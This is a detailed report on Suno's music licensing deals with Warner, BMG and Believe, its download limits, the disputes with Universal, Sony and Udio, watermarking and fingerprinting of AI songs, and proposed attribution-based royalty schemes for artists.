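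Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner and promised to keep it running. The companies said combining Suno and Songkick would bring artists and fans closer together. They did not disclose the price.

Several of the most important terms remain secret:

- how much Suno pays Warner, and Warner's share of the revenue
- how long the licence lasts, and whether Suno could keep using v6 after it ended
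- which recordings Warner supplied
- whether Warner received shares in Suno.

Brody confirmed to Axios that Suno shares revenue with rights holders, but declined to disclose financial terms. Music Business Worldwide has heard that Warner received equity in Suno, according to its article *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*, but this is unconfirmed. Suno's valuation more than doubled in the seven months after the settlement, so a stake acquired at the time could have roughly doubled in value. Any such stake would give Warner a reason to defend Suno beyond the licence fees. Universal and Sony have tried to obtain the deal's terms through the 2024 lawsuit, according to AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026).

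### How Suno put the download limits into practice

Suno took almost nine months to publish figures for the limits. *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) set them out on 10 August, and they took effect on 3 September. The table below compares them with the number of songs a subscriber can generate. The costs assume that the subscriber pays monthly, uses every credit on new songs and, before September, downloaded all of them.

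| Plan | Downloads | Share of possible songs | Cost per download before | Cost per download now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 7 in total | under 3% of one month's songs | $0 | $0 |
| Pro | 20 a month | 4% | 2 cents | 50 cents |
| Premier | 60 a month | 3% | 1.5 cents | 50 cents |

According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song and its stems count as one download, however many times the user downloads them and in whatever format. Failed downloads don't count, and unused downloads expire at the end of the month. Subscribers can buy more, though Suno gave no price in August.

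The limits also apply to songs made before September, so someone with 1,000 songs in their library had 24 days' notice to save them. Suno offers people who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads only a link to instructions for cancelling. If they cancel, they drop to the free plan's limits.

Subscribers must now also spend a download on a song before they can release, sell or license it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Even then, they can't make commercial use of a remix of another user's song. Suno's terms forbid recording a song as it plays. They also forbid stream ripping, which Universal and Sony accuse Suno of doing to YouTube. Suno has reserved the right to mark each file with a watermark or other data showing which plan it came from and whether the download was permitted. It has not said how it would catch someone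 who records a song as it plays.

Suno was more generous to free users than the agreement Warner had announced, which allowed them no downloads. This may have changed. Mubert (2026), a competitor citing Suno's help pages in October, says that the seven downloads are only for accounts opened before 3 September, and that newer accounts get occasional trial downloads.

Suno says the limits are meant to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". It means people who generate thousands of songs, upload them to streaming services and use software to play them, collecting royalties without real listeners. The limits have raised the price of exporting 1,000 songs a month from $30, for one Premier account, to $500, for 50 Pro accounts.

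That may not be enough to stop it. If a streaming service pays a third of a cent per play, 150 fake plays cover the 50 cents. Premier subscribers can also download from Studio without limit. Suno says this protects professional work, but its FAQ doesn't restrict how many finished songs can be downloaded this way.

The limits also do little to reduce the total number of songs that leave Suno. If each of its 2 million subscribers used only a Pro allowance, 40 million songs could leave every month. The French streaming service Deezer said in January that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day from all sources, or 1.8 million a month, which is less than a twentieth of that number. The limits are aimed at individual abusers, but Universal's objection is much broader.

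### Udio and the closed platform

Udio's case shows what Universal wanted instead. Former Google DeepMind researchers built the service, which turned text into songs much as Suno did. It opened in April 2024, and that June the three major labels sued Udio and Suno at the same time.

On 30 October 2025, Universal Music Group (2025) announced that it had settled with Udio and licensed its recordings and publishing catalogue to the company. Udio would build a new subscription service, trained on authorised music, to launch in 2026. Subscribers could customise, stream and share music, but only on Udio's platform. Until then, the existing service would stay open with its songs inside a "walled garden", and Udio would add filters and fingerprinting, which identifies a recording by its sound. Udio turned off downloads and gave users 48 hours to retrieve their songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's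 *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’*.

Warner settled with Udio on similar terms on 19 November, six days before it announced its agreement with Suno. Udio later signed deals with Believe, the publisher Kobalt and the independent labels' agency Merlin. Warner and Believe have now licensed both Udio, a closed platform, and Suno, which allows downloads.

Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, defended the closed platform in a May interview with the same site, Music Business Worldwide (*Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music*). He said more than 90 percent of Udio's users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song, so the new service will let them do this openly with artists who have opted in. For example, users could have one artist cover another's song from a different era. Sanchez argued that most artists and rights holders would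 accept this only with tight control over where the results go.

The new Udio is a different product from v6. Suno blocks prompts that directly ask for a song like a known artist's, so a typical Suno download is a new song that doesn't imitate anyone in particular. A typical song from the new Udio will imitate a named singer, who has much more reason to object if it appears on Spotify. Some of the difference between the two companies' rules therefore comes from what they sell.

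Sanchez doesn't treat the closed platform as permanent, either. He said users might be able to take songs off Udio in two to five years, if everyone involved was comfortable with it. When Ingham raised the record industry's failed attempts to lock CDs against copying, Sanchez called Udio's controls a best effort. Anyone can record a song as it plays, so a closed platform can only make copying inconvenient and give the company grounds to demand that copies be taken down.

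### Universal's reasons

Universal has explained its position mainly through Michael Nash, its chief digital officer. In Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026), Nash argued that services without a closed platform use artists' content and brands to make derivatives that compete with those artists elsewhere. He also said Universal would have had trouble persuading artists to opt in to such a service. Asked whether this was why Universal had no deal with Suno, he said he had to be careful because of the lawsuit, but would answer yes if the question were rhetorical.

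The point about persuading artists is a good one. A label might ask a singer to let fans write new verses for her hits in a copy of her voice. This might be a harmless way for fans to enjoy her music if the results stay inside one app. But if fans can release them, they will appear beside her own songs in search results, and she may well refuse, leaving no product to sell. However, this reasoning applies to songs built around an artist, which v6 doesn't make. To extend it to everything Suno generates, Universal has to argue that all of it derives from the recordings Suno trained on, which is much more contentious.

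Universal's other worry is the dilution of royalties. Streaming services usually put a share of their revenue in a pool and divide it by plays. If the pool is *R*, a label's recordings get *a* plays and the total is *N*, the label receives

*R* × *a* / *N*

AI songs can reduce this in two ways. They can add plays, which makes *N* bigger, or they can draw listeners away from the label's music, which makes *a* smaller. Suppose the pool is $100 million and a label has 30 percent of the plays, so it receives $30 million. If AI songs take 10 percent of all plays and every label's share shrinks in proportion, the label's share falls to 27 percent and it loses $3 million.

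Nash told Billboard that Universal pulled its music from TikTok in early 2024 because TikTok had proposed paying for AI-generated content on the same basis as artists' music. Nash called this "a hill we would die on". Universal's music returned three months later, under an agreement that protected its royalties from dilution by purely AI-generated content. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music, superfans in 2026 memo* (2026) reports that Grainge, Universal's chief executive, told staff in January that companies do artists "a grave disservice" when they validate business models that promote the growth of "AI slop" on streaming services. The memo didn't name Warner, which had signed with Suno six weeks earlier.

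So far, though, the dilution seems to be small. *Record Business Dilution Theory* (McBrearty, 2026) discusses an earnings call on 6 March at which Nash told investors that AI-generated music made up less than half a percent of organic consumption. Nash said the case for dilution had been "massively over-extrapolated from a few anecdotes". In the example above, half a percent would cost the label $150,000 out of $30 million. Nash was reassuring investors and Grainge's memo was meant to rally staff, but it is still awkward for Universal to tell investors that the threat from AI songs is small and staff that it is grave.

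The word "organic" excludes fake plays. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its service were fraudulent, and removed those plays from its royalty pool. A service that was worse at detecting them would pay royalties on them. Grainge's memo also says that Universal's agreements with streaming services already keep AI slop out of the pool that pays its artists. Where those clauses work, a Suno song on Spotify might take listeners from Universal's artists but shouldn't dilute their pool. But the clauses depend on services recognising AI songs, which is harder when a person has written the lyrics or re-recorded the vocals.

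Universal's dilution argument is therefore stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. AI tracks already make up 39 percent of what Deezer receives each day, so it would be unwise to assume that their share of listening will stay below half a percent. But a forecast is a weaker reason for closing every platform now, when labels could also ask for lower limits or better labelling.

### Why Suno and Warner accept downloads

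Suno's side of the argument comes largely from Paul Sinclair, its chief music officer, who spent nearly two decades at Warner before joining in July 2025. In a LinkedIn post on 2 February 2026, "Open Studios, not walled gardens", Sinclair argued that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, there would be no streaming as people know it, no licensed platforms for users' own videos, and no bedroom producers with hits on the Billboard Hot 100.

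The streaming example does little to support Sinclair's argument. Spotify subscribers can play almost any song, but they can't take the files away and release them, so streaming is itself a closed system. It rescued the industry from file sharing, which was open. The bedroom producers are a better example, because they needed software whose output they could release anywhere. Sinclair's argument works only if Suno is mainly a tool for making music, like a recording program, rather than a service for enjoying it. Shulman's own statement that most users take their songs nowhere else suggests that most people use Suno for enjoyment, so a closed platform would change little for them.

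A ban on taking songs off the platform would matter a great deal to the minority of users who do so. Suno tells paying subscribers that they own their songs, but ownership would be worth little if they could use them only on Suno. Xania Monet could not have reached the Billboard charts from a closed platform, a songwriter could not take a demo to a producer, and a podcaster could not use a generated theme tune. These users are probably also the customers most willing to pay.

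Opponents of Suno quickly replied to Sinclair. The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, an open letter from artists' representatives first published on 23 February, disputes the claim that closed systems deny people access. It uses the Deezer figures to argue that Suno may have become a "fraud-fodder factory". The letter predates the download limits, which at least partly address that complaint. Its figures also cover all AI music on Deezer, so they don't establish how much of the fraud involves Suno songs.

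Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, gave a more commercial defence on a Semafor podcast on 14 August. He argued that few new services attract large numbers of users, and that a music company should embrace one that is willing to move to licensed models. Trying to kill it, he said, would leave its users looking for a substitute. If they settled on "an unlicensed, open-source model" beyond the labels' reach, artists and songwriters would get nothing.

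Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) covers a note Kyncl sent to staff at the v6 launch. In it, he also said that Warner's artists would for the first time earn money when people make music as well as when they listen to it. He expects this income to grow as Spotify, Udio and others start similar services. He called licensing Warner's most effective lever but said litigation still mattered. Warner and Sony had sued Anthropic the month before.

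Kyncl shares some of Universal's fears. AI songs that reach the charts don't seem to bother him much, but he sees more risk in a mass of average music that fills hours of passive listening and takes money from the royalty pool. Warner is trying to deal with this in its negotiations with streaming services. Kyncl would control AI songs where people hear them, while Nash would control them where people make them. Kyncl's approach works only if every major service cooperates and detects AI music reliably. Nash's seems harder, because every popular generator would have to be closed, including free ones that anybody can run at home.

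The two executives also draw on opposite experiences. Kyncl worked at YouTube from 2010 to 2022 and saw lawsuits over users' uploads give way to licences that, by his account, made billions of dollars for everybody. Nash saw Universal leave TikTok and return on better terms. Which experience is the better guide depends on whether refusing a licence puts much pressure on Suno. TikTok needed Universal's songs because its users wanted to put them in their videos. Suno has released a new model without a licence from Universal, so withholding one does less damage. Universal can put pressure on Suno mostly through the courts. If it wins there, it could demand a closed platform or a lot of money, but if it loses, Warner will have had years of income that Universal turned down.

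### Sony's position

Sony has said much less than Universal. Its clearest statement dates from May 2024, a month before the majors sued Suno. In remarks reported by Fortune (2024), it said, "We support artists and songwriters taking the lead in embracing new technologies". At the same time it published a declaration that nobody may train AI on its music without permission. Sony was taking a position on consent and didn't mention downloads or closed platforms.

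Sony's actions since then are consistent with it. According to Music Business Worldwide, the AI music company Klay became the first to have licences from all three majors in November 2025. Sony is therefore willing to license this technology. Sony has also joined the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media, a policy group. According to The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026), it was the first music company to do so, on 23 September, five days after suing Suno for the second time.

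But Sony is still suing Udio, despite Udio's closed platform. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony brought a second case in New York, over thousands of recordings, after failing to get the first one expanded. Universal might come to terms if Suno abolished downloads, but there is little reason to think that this alone would satisfy Sony. Sony hasn't said what else it wants, but it may be more money for past training or a court ruling that such training is illegal.

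### Talks and their breakdown

In April 2026 the Financial Times, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, reported that Suno's talks with Universal had made little progress in recent months and that Suno had also failed to agree terms with Sony. The newspaper's sources said both companies rejected Suno's way of distributing AI music. One person involved described "ongoing engagement" but "no path forward with the current proposal".

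AI Law Wiki lists more commercial sticking points: the rate per track, whether Universal and Sony would get shares in Suno and at what valuation, and how far Suno could use their catalogues for training. It is a weaker source than the Financial Times, but the two accounts are compatible, because a company can object to downloads on principle and still accept them for the right price. If Warner did receive equity in 2025, its competitors would naturally ask for some too, and Suno's valuation has risen since then, so the same percentage would be much more expensive to give away.

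Universal has instead continued to license its music to Suno's competitors. On 10 September, the day after v6 came out, Universal Music Group (2026) announced an agreement with the AI audio company ElevenLabs for a platform on which fans can remix and combine tracks by participating artists. It was ElevenLabs' first deal with a major label. Universal and Sony filed the lawsuit over v6 on 18 September.

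By early December neither Universal nor Sony had announced a settlement with Suno. In the latest known step, on 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the new case until it had ruled on fair use in the old one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). That ruling would help set the price of any deal. If a judge decides that training on recordings is fair use, Suno will have much less reason to pay Universal and Sony, and if not, they can ask for far more than Suno would offer today. Both sides have a reason to wait while each thinks it might win.

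## The BMG and Believe agreements of 2026

Suno announced agreements with two smaller companies in the month before v6 came out, BMG on 12 August 2026 and Believe on 8 September. Universal and Sony had still not signed. BMG and Believe both say they are giving musicians a choice, but BMG controls many of the rights it has licensed to Suno, while Believe mostly has to ask its customers for them.

### What BMG licensed

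BMG is the world's fourth-largest music company, according to MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* reports that BMG represents more than 3 million songs and recordings, including work by Tina Turner, Paul Simon and Jelly Roll. The agreement covers both recordings and compositions. BMG was clearer about this than Warner, which left it uncertain whether its own deal included its publishing business.

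The agreement can't cover any share of a song that belongs to another company. BMG expected to complete its merger with Concord, another large rights holder, in the last quarter of 2026, which would expand BMG's catalogue. Neither BMG's announcement nor Suno's mentions Concord's music.

The agreement also settles Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and compositions, according to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026). BMG was not part of the 2024 lawsuit, so it apparently obtained this settlement without going to court. The companies did not disclose a sum or say whether musicians who decline to take part will share in it. A ruling twelve days earlier may have helped BMG. The Munich court had ordered Suno to pay damages to GEMA, and although that judgment wasn't final, it gave Suno a new reason to settle with a German-owned publisher.

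It is less clear what the musicians can choose. BMG says that artists and songwriters "who choose to participate" will have their rights protected and be paid for their music. This could mean that Suno trains only on the work of people who have agreed, or that BMG supplies its catalogue for training and the musicians choose only whether to join later products. *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (Shulman, 2026) fits the second reading better, because it ties the opt-in to new "economic opportunities" and doesn't mention consent to training.

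The difference matters most for people who never reply. If a BMG songwriter ignores the invitation, her songs stay out of v6 under the first reading but may go in under the second. Her contract with BMG might settle the question, but it isn't public. Artists' groups had already raised the issue of consent in June. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) quotes their demand that the future of music be "built with artists, songwriters and their representatives, not imposed on them".

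### How Believe's artists and labels take part

Believe owns some labels and can probably license their recordings much as BMG does. It needs the owner's consent for most other music, so the agreement that Believe (2026) announced covers only "participating repertoire" from Believe and TuneCore, its service for musicians without a label.

If a singer has signed her recordings over to a small label that uses Believe, the label can presumably agree on her behalf, unless her contract forbids it. And a musician who records a cover version can't license the composition. Believe refers only to "music" and doesn't explain how it handles such cases.

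TuneCore already had a system for collecting permissions, called the AI & Data Protection Program 2.0. In August it covered licences with ElevenLabs and Udio. Believe's announcement of the Suno deal doesn't mention the programme, so the arrangements for Suno may differ. If they are the same, TuneCore's help page shows how they would work:

1. The artist joins the programme. This one step allows TuneCore to include their music in licensed training for models that make general songs, as opposed to imitations of the artist.
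2. When a partner plans something tied to the artist, such as remixes or a copy of their voice, TuneCore sends them the details and waits 20 days before sharing any music.
3. The artist can opt out during those 20 days. Otherwise, the partner may use the music, though it doesn't have to.
4. The artist can also leave later, in which case TuneCore tells the partner to stop any future use.

Leaving later doesn't remove a song's influence from a model Suno has already trained on it. Training changes the model's internal values, and deleting the song's file doesn't change them back, so Suno would have to train the model again without the song. The decision to join therefore matters more than the option to leave, and someone who joined in August with ElevenLabs in mind might not expect that decision to cover Suno as well.

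The 20-day window is also hard to reconcile with Believe's promise that artists and labels can "opt in" to the products it develops with Suno. Under TuneCore's existing rules, an artist who has joined the programme and misses the message takes part by default. Believe would need to ask for separate consent to make these products opt-in in the ordinary sense.

In return, participating artists get paid, though Believe hasn't published a rate. Believe also promises them Suno's "training protections", transparency tools and download limits. It doesn't define the protections, but *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) describes a likely example. Suno leaves artists' names out of its training descriptions so that a model doesn't learn to connect a name with a sound. The transparency tools and download limits apply to Suno's users generally, so they should help artists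 who refuse just as much, which leaves payment as the main reason to join.

### How Believe went from blocking Suno to distributing its songs

On 30 April 2026, Believe and TuneCore began automatically blocking tracks made wholly or partly on unlicensed AI music services, including Suno, which Believe called "pirate studios". In Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said that Suno's existing models were unlikely ever to get licences, and that songs made with them were illegal and would remain so "for the foreseeable future". He warned that other distributors were creating a "litigation time bomb" for themselves. Believe also wrote to the main streaming services, urging them to use similar detection software.

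Ladegaillerie wasn't opposed to AI music. Believe announced licences for ElevenLabs and Udio on the same day. A week later, Forsgren (2026) announced in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that Google would offer its music generator to Believe's and TuneCore's artists. Ladegaillerie also didn't share Universal's objection to downloads. He thought closed platforms were fine for fans who wanted to experiment with an artist's work, but not for artists using AI in their own songs. He called open platforms "great", provided they had proper licences and paid artists fairly for training.

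Four months later, Believe agreed to distribute songs made with Suno's new models. It attributed the change to "the progress achieved in recent months for artists". By then Suno had signed an agreement with BMG, announced watermarks and download limits, and promised to retire the earlier models. Shulman (2026) also credits "many candid conversations" in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*. Believe probably had a commercial reason too, since it and TuneCore make money from distributing music and the block turned some of it away. Ladegaillerie had admitted in April that TuneCore was being criticised for the block on musicians' forums.

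Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026) points out that the reversal doesn't extend to songs from the earlier models. A subscriber with a finished v5.5 album still can't count on releasing it through TuneCore. She could cover each song in v6 and submit the new versions, but Believe hasn't said whether it would accept them. Ladegaillerie's prediction about the earlier models was also right for Believe, which never licensed them.

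It is less certain that v6 meets the standard Believe set in the spring. In August, TuneCore was telling artists that it would distribute tracks made even partly with AI only if the models were "trained on fully licensed datasets". Suno says that v6 contains no Universal or Sony data, but those companies argue that it inherits the infringement of the earlier models. If a court agrees, Ladegaillerie's warning to other distributors could apply to Believe.

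The effect on Suno's users, good or bad, was probably small. Music Business Worldwide cited a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, which found that Suno had produced over 90 percent of the most popular AI tracks on streaming services. DistroKid, a competitor of Believe, had distributed more than three quarters of them. Most successful Suno musicians were therefore already releasing their music without Believe.

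### Watermarks and fingerprints

To follow its new policy, Believe has to recognise Suno songs and distinguish those made with v6 from those made with earlier models. Suno says that its watermarks and fingerprints, which help identify songs in different ways, will apply to music distributed through Believe and TuneCore.

A watermark is a faint signal that software adds to the audio and that listeners can't hear. Suno hasn't explained its method, and Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* called the details vague. A simple textbook version shows the principle. Let *x*ᵢ be the numbers that make up the music, *w*ᵢ a secret random sequence of +1s and −1s, and *α* the strength of the mark. The marked audio is *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *αw*ᵢ. A detector that knows the secret sequence multiplies the two together and takes the average over *n* numbers:

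(1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = *α* + (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

The music is unrelated to the secret sequence, so the last term is close to zero, typically the music's average strength divided by √*n*. Ten seconds of audio at 48,000 numbers a second gives an *n* of 480,000, so this term is typically about 0.14 percent of the music's strength. A mark at 1 percent would be about seven times larger, and unmarked audio would almost never produce a result that large.

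This simple version fails if someone speeds the song up slightly, because the audio no longer lines up with the secret sequence. Better systems search for the right alignment or hide the mark in features that survive editing. Suno says its tools are resistant to tampering but hasn't published tests. No watermark can survive if a band re-records the song, because the new recording contains none of Suno's audio. TuneCore's rule would still apply, but TuneCore would have to rely on the musicians to admit using AI.

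Fingerprinting identifies a recording without adding anything to the audio. As ScoreDetect's *Audio Watermarking vs. Audio Fingerprinting* explains, software reduces the recording to a short summary of its distinctive features and looks for a match in a database, which is how Shazam identifies songs. Suno already uses outside companies, including Audible Magic, to check the audio that users upload. If it also gave distributors fingerprints of its own songs, they could recognise a file that had lost its watermark, or catch someone uploading the same song under 50 names.

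The main limit of fingerprinting is the size of the database. Shazam's holds tens of millions of tracks, and Suno's users generate about 49 million songs a week. Suno could greatly reduce the work by registering only songs that people download. Alterations are a problem too. Scienceline's *AI music is more common and harder to catch than ever* (2025) describes people changing the pitch of copyrighted tracks to get them past YouTube's checks. Fingerprints are also better at matching recordings than voices. According to Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*, no comprehensive database links voices to artists' names, and some singers have several distinct styles.

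Suno also labels new downloads as AI-generated and made with Suno. These labels, called content credentials, are stored in the file's data in a standard format called C2PA. Anyone can check a file for the label on Suno's website, but the checker can't detect AI music that lacks it. Converting a file to another format can remove the label, and songs downloaded before Suno introduced it don't have one.

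For those older files, Believe needs a detector that analyses the audio itself. Its first such detector, AI Radar, recognised 98 percent of AI-made recordings and 93 percent of deepfakes in 2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe has developed software that detects AI-made music with 98% accuracy*. In April 2026 Ladegaillerie said the technology had become "99% reliable" and could identify the model used to make a track.

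Even 99 percent accuracy leaves many mistakes. Suppose a distributor receives 100,000 tracks and 44 percent are AI-generated, the share Deezer reported in April. If the detector classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly, it misses 440 AI tracks and wrongly flags 560 human ones. Telling v6 from v5.5 may be harder, and Believe has published no figure for that.

### Differences between the two agreements

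| | BMG | Believe |
|---|---|---|
| Music covered | BMG's recordings and compositions | Music from participating artists and labels |
| Consent | Artists and songwriters choose whether to participate, but perhaps not in training | Participation needed for training, with a separate opt-in for new products |
| Suno's past use | Settled | Not mentioned |
| Distribution of Suno songs | Not mentioned | Allowed for the new models only |

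On consent, Believe's artists seem to have the better terms, because Believe expressly limits the training music to participants.

Believe's announcement doesn't mention past use, possibly because Believe couldn't give up claims belonging to thousands of independent musicians without asking them. A TuneCore artist whose recordings Suno copied for an earlier model has presumably kept whatever claim she had. BMG, however, could settle claims over rights it controlled, and its artists probably can't make fresh claims where it has done so.

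Believe mainly offers a way to reach listeners, but streaming services don't have to carry every song a distributor accepts. On 25 November, Tidal announced a ban on AI-generated music (Catlin, 2026, *A Major Music Streaming Service Announces Sweeping AI Music Ban*). It plans to remove more than 27 million tracks (Morales, 2026, *Tidal to ban AI-generated music and remove more than 27 million tracks*). Even when a service carries a song, its maker may not receive the full royalty. Under Suno's terms, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, rights holders "may also have the right to collect revenue" when users distribute songs elsewhere.

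## How rights holders and artists are paid

On 9 September 2026, Suno began sharing part of its revenue with Warner, BMG and Believe. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that these companies "are responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". An artist's income from v6 therefore depends on Suno's agreement with the licensor and the licensor's agreement with the artist. The companies haven't published the rates in the first agreement, and the second is usually private too.

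### From the subscriber to the artist

It is fairly clear who pays whom, but not how much. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 for a month of the Pro plan. The percentages below are invented.

1. Suno shares 20 percent with its licensors, which is $2, and keeps the rest.
2. Warner gets 60 percent of that, or $1.20. BMG and Believe get the other 80 cents.
3. Warner assigns 80 cents to recordings and 40 cents to compositions.
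4. Warner's labels pass on a quarter of the recording money, so their artists get 20 cents between them.

If all 2 million subscribers paid $10, Warner's recording artists would share $400,000 a month.

The real figures could be several times higher or lower. In February, Suno reported revenue of $300 million a year. At that rate, each percentage point of revenue it shares is worth $3 million a year, or 12.5 cents per subscriber per month. Even if BMG alone received 10% of revenue, it would get only about $10 a year for each of its 3 million songs and recordings.

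Step 3 assumes that Warner's deal covers compositions, which the 2025 announcement left unclear. In a note to staff at the v6 launch, obtained by Axios, Kyncl said that Warner's "artists and songwriters" will share in the subscription revenue, which suggests that the deal covers at least some compositions. In step 4, an artist may not receive any cash from her part of the 20 cents, because labels usually pay an advance and then keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered it.

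### What the companies have not disclosed

Suno and its licensors haven't disclosed:

- the percentage that Suno shares, and whether it deducts costs such as computing and app-store fees first
- whether any licensor gets a minimum payment, which would protect it if subscriptions fell
- how Suno divides the money among Warner, BMG and Believe
- how much Suno paid for past use of the licensors' music, and whether artists get any of it.

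The licensors may not share a single pool. If Suno promised each one its own percentage, the BMG deal cost Warner nothing. If they do share a pool, each new licensor reduces the others' shares unless it also brings in subscribers. Warner would then have a financial reason to be wary of a deal between Suno and Universal, although Brody says more licences are "absolutely our goal".

Payments for past use are the hardest for artists to trace. A lump sum for a whole catalogue isn't tied to any particular recording, so a contract that promises a singer a percentage of the income from her own recordings may not determine her share of the lump sum.

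All three licensors have promised musicians money, but none has given a rate. Shortly before the Suno deal, Warner's Kyncl wrote that licensing would let artists and songwriters "share in every dollar that's earned", according to Music Business Worldwide. BMG's Celine Joshua promised "clear economics" in a statement published by Bertelsmann, but BMG hasn't published the terms. Believe has said only that it will pay artists who consent to take part.

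Constantin is more sceptical, writing that the labels get paid from launch day while artists have no payment structure yet. That fairly describes the artist-based products Suno is still planning, for which it promises participants separate payments. Artists may still earn something from v6 in the meantime, because Kyncl's note refers to Suno's existing subscribers. But the note gives no method or date, so Warner artists can't tell from it what they will receive or when.

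### Three ways to divide the money

When someone streams Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You", the service can count the play and identify which recording to pay for. When a Suno subscriber asks for a power ballad, the model generates a new song that may draw on thousands of recordings, with no record of which ones. Whoever divides the money therefore has to choose a rule for splitting it.

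The simplest rule is to pay the same amount for every recording supplied. This is easy to check, but a hit would earn no more than a forgotten B-side, and a label could increase its share by supplying thousands of hours of rain sounds.

Paying by market share would use figures the industry already has, such as Spotify plays, and would suit the major labels and their stars. But a song's popularity is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. A model already trained on a thousand similar pop hits may gain little from another, and more from an obscure recording in a style it lacks.

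Attribution is meant to measure the usefulness of each recording or catalogue by estimating how much it influenced the model's output. It is the fairest of these payment rules in principle, but by far the hardest to apply.

The table illustrates how much the choice matters, using the $400,000 a month from the earlier example and assuming that Warner supplied 500,000 recordings. A pop singer made 50 of them and gets 1 percent of all plays of Warner's music. A blues guitarist made 400 but gets only 0.01 percent of the plays. Many of Suno's users ask for blues, so an attribution program credits him with 0.1 percent of the total influence and the singer with 0.2 percent. These numbers are also invented, and the table assumes that both artists have the same royalty rate.

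| Method | Pop singer's share | Pop singer's monthly income | Guitarist's share | Guitarist's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue size | 0.01% | $40 | 0.08% | $320 |
| Market share | 1% | $4,000 | 0.01% | $40 |
| Attribution | 0.2% | $800 | 0.1% | $400 |

If Warner divides the money by market share instead of catalogue size, the singer earns a hundred times as much and the guitarist an eighth as much. Suno pays Warner the same amount whichever method Warner uses. Warner could also divide half the money by catalogue size and half by market share, which would give the singer $2,020 and the guitarist $180.

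If the licensors share one pool, Suno must also choose whether to divide it among them by catalogue size or by market share. Believe works with many little-known musicians, so it would probably receive more if the split were based on catalogue size. Warner chose which of its music to supply for training, and if it supplied a small number of hits, it would receive more under a split by market share.

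### How attribution works

The most direct way to measure an artist's influence is to train the model again without her music and see what changes. If *V*(*N*) is the value of a model trained on all the catalogues, and *V*(*N* − *j*) is its value without catalogue *j*, that catalogue's contribution is

*a*ⱼ = *V*(*N*) − *V*(*N* − *j*)

Crediting each artist with the revenue a model would lose without their music takes a separate training run for every artist, which would be far too expensive for a commercial model with thousands of them. It can also be unfair to similar artists. Suppose a model earns $100 without two similar soul singers, $110 with either one and $112 with both. Removing one singer when both are included lowers revenue by only $2, so each is credited with $2, although together they added $12.

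A method based on the work of the economist Lloyd Shapley avoids this by averaging each singer's contribution over every order they could have joined in. Whoever joins first adds $10 and whoever joins second adds $2, so each gets $6. But 20 catalogues can form more than a million combinations, and an exact answer would require training a model on each one.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes methods that estimate a training work's influence on a model's output without retraining the model. Other researchers have proposed basing royalties on such estimates. The paper contrasts these methods with searching the training collection for music that resembles the output. Similarity can show that a model has reproduced a particular song, but it cannot by itself establish influence. For example, a generated blues song may resemble a guitarist's work only because both use the same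 twelve-bar pattern.

Recording which music goes into each generation is much easier. One proposed system, described in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), stores music in separate blocks and logs every use of a block. This would suit a remix, where the user starts from a known song, but the log wouldn't cover what the model had learned in training. Researchers have tried to address this by checking outputs for training tracks missing from the log. According to the tutorial, neither the log nor the check fully shows how training influenced an output or what creators should receive.

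### Whether attribution is accurate enough to pay people

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution as a basis for payment. They used Stable Audio Open, an openly available diffusion model, with 22 catalogues of freely licensed music. They measured the effect of leaving out each catalogue and compared it with estimates from two faster methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK. A second experiment used a model that writes melodies and harmonies as symbols, with 100 catalogues and two other methods.

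Two methods could rank the creators similarly and still give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude. That might be acceptable for a list of influences, but payments depend on the scores themselves. If the blues guitarist's score were ten times too high, he would get about $4,000 a month instead of $400, and other artists would get less. For six of the 22 creators under EKFAC, and three under D-TRAK, higher scores went with lower true contributions.

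To turn this into a payment rule, Zhang and colleagues define the informativeness of a creator's score as

*I* = Cov(*â*, *a*) / Var(*â*)

where *a* is the true contribution and *â* the estimate. This is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the estimate rises by one. If the errors are random, *I* lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the errors vary as much as the true contributions do, and 0.1 when their variance is nine times as large.

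Each creator gets a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the method attributes to them. The recommended royalty rate is *I* / *α*, with a maximum of 1, where *I* is the informativeness of the creator's score and *α* measures how much the creator dislikes unpredictable income. With *α* at 1, a creator whose score has an informativeness of 0.5 would get half of the attributed revenue, and one at 0.1 would get a tenth. The fixed fee covers any further amount needed to get the creator to sign.

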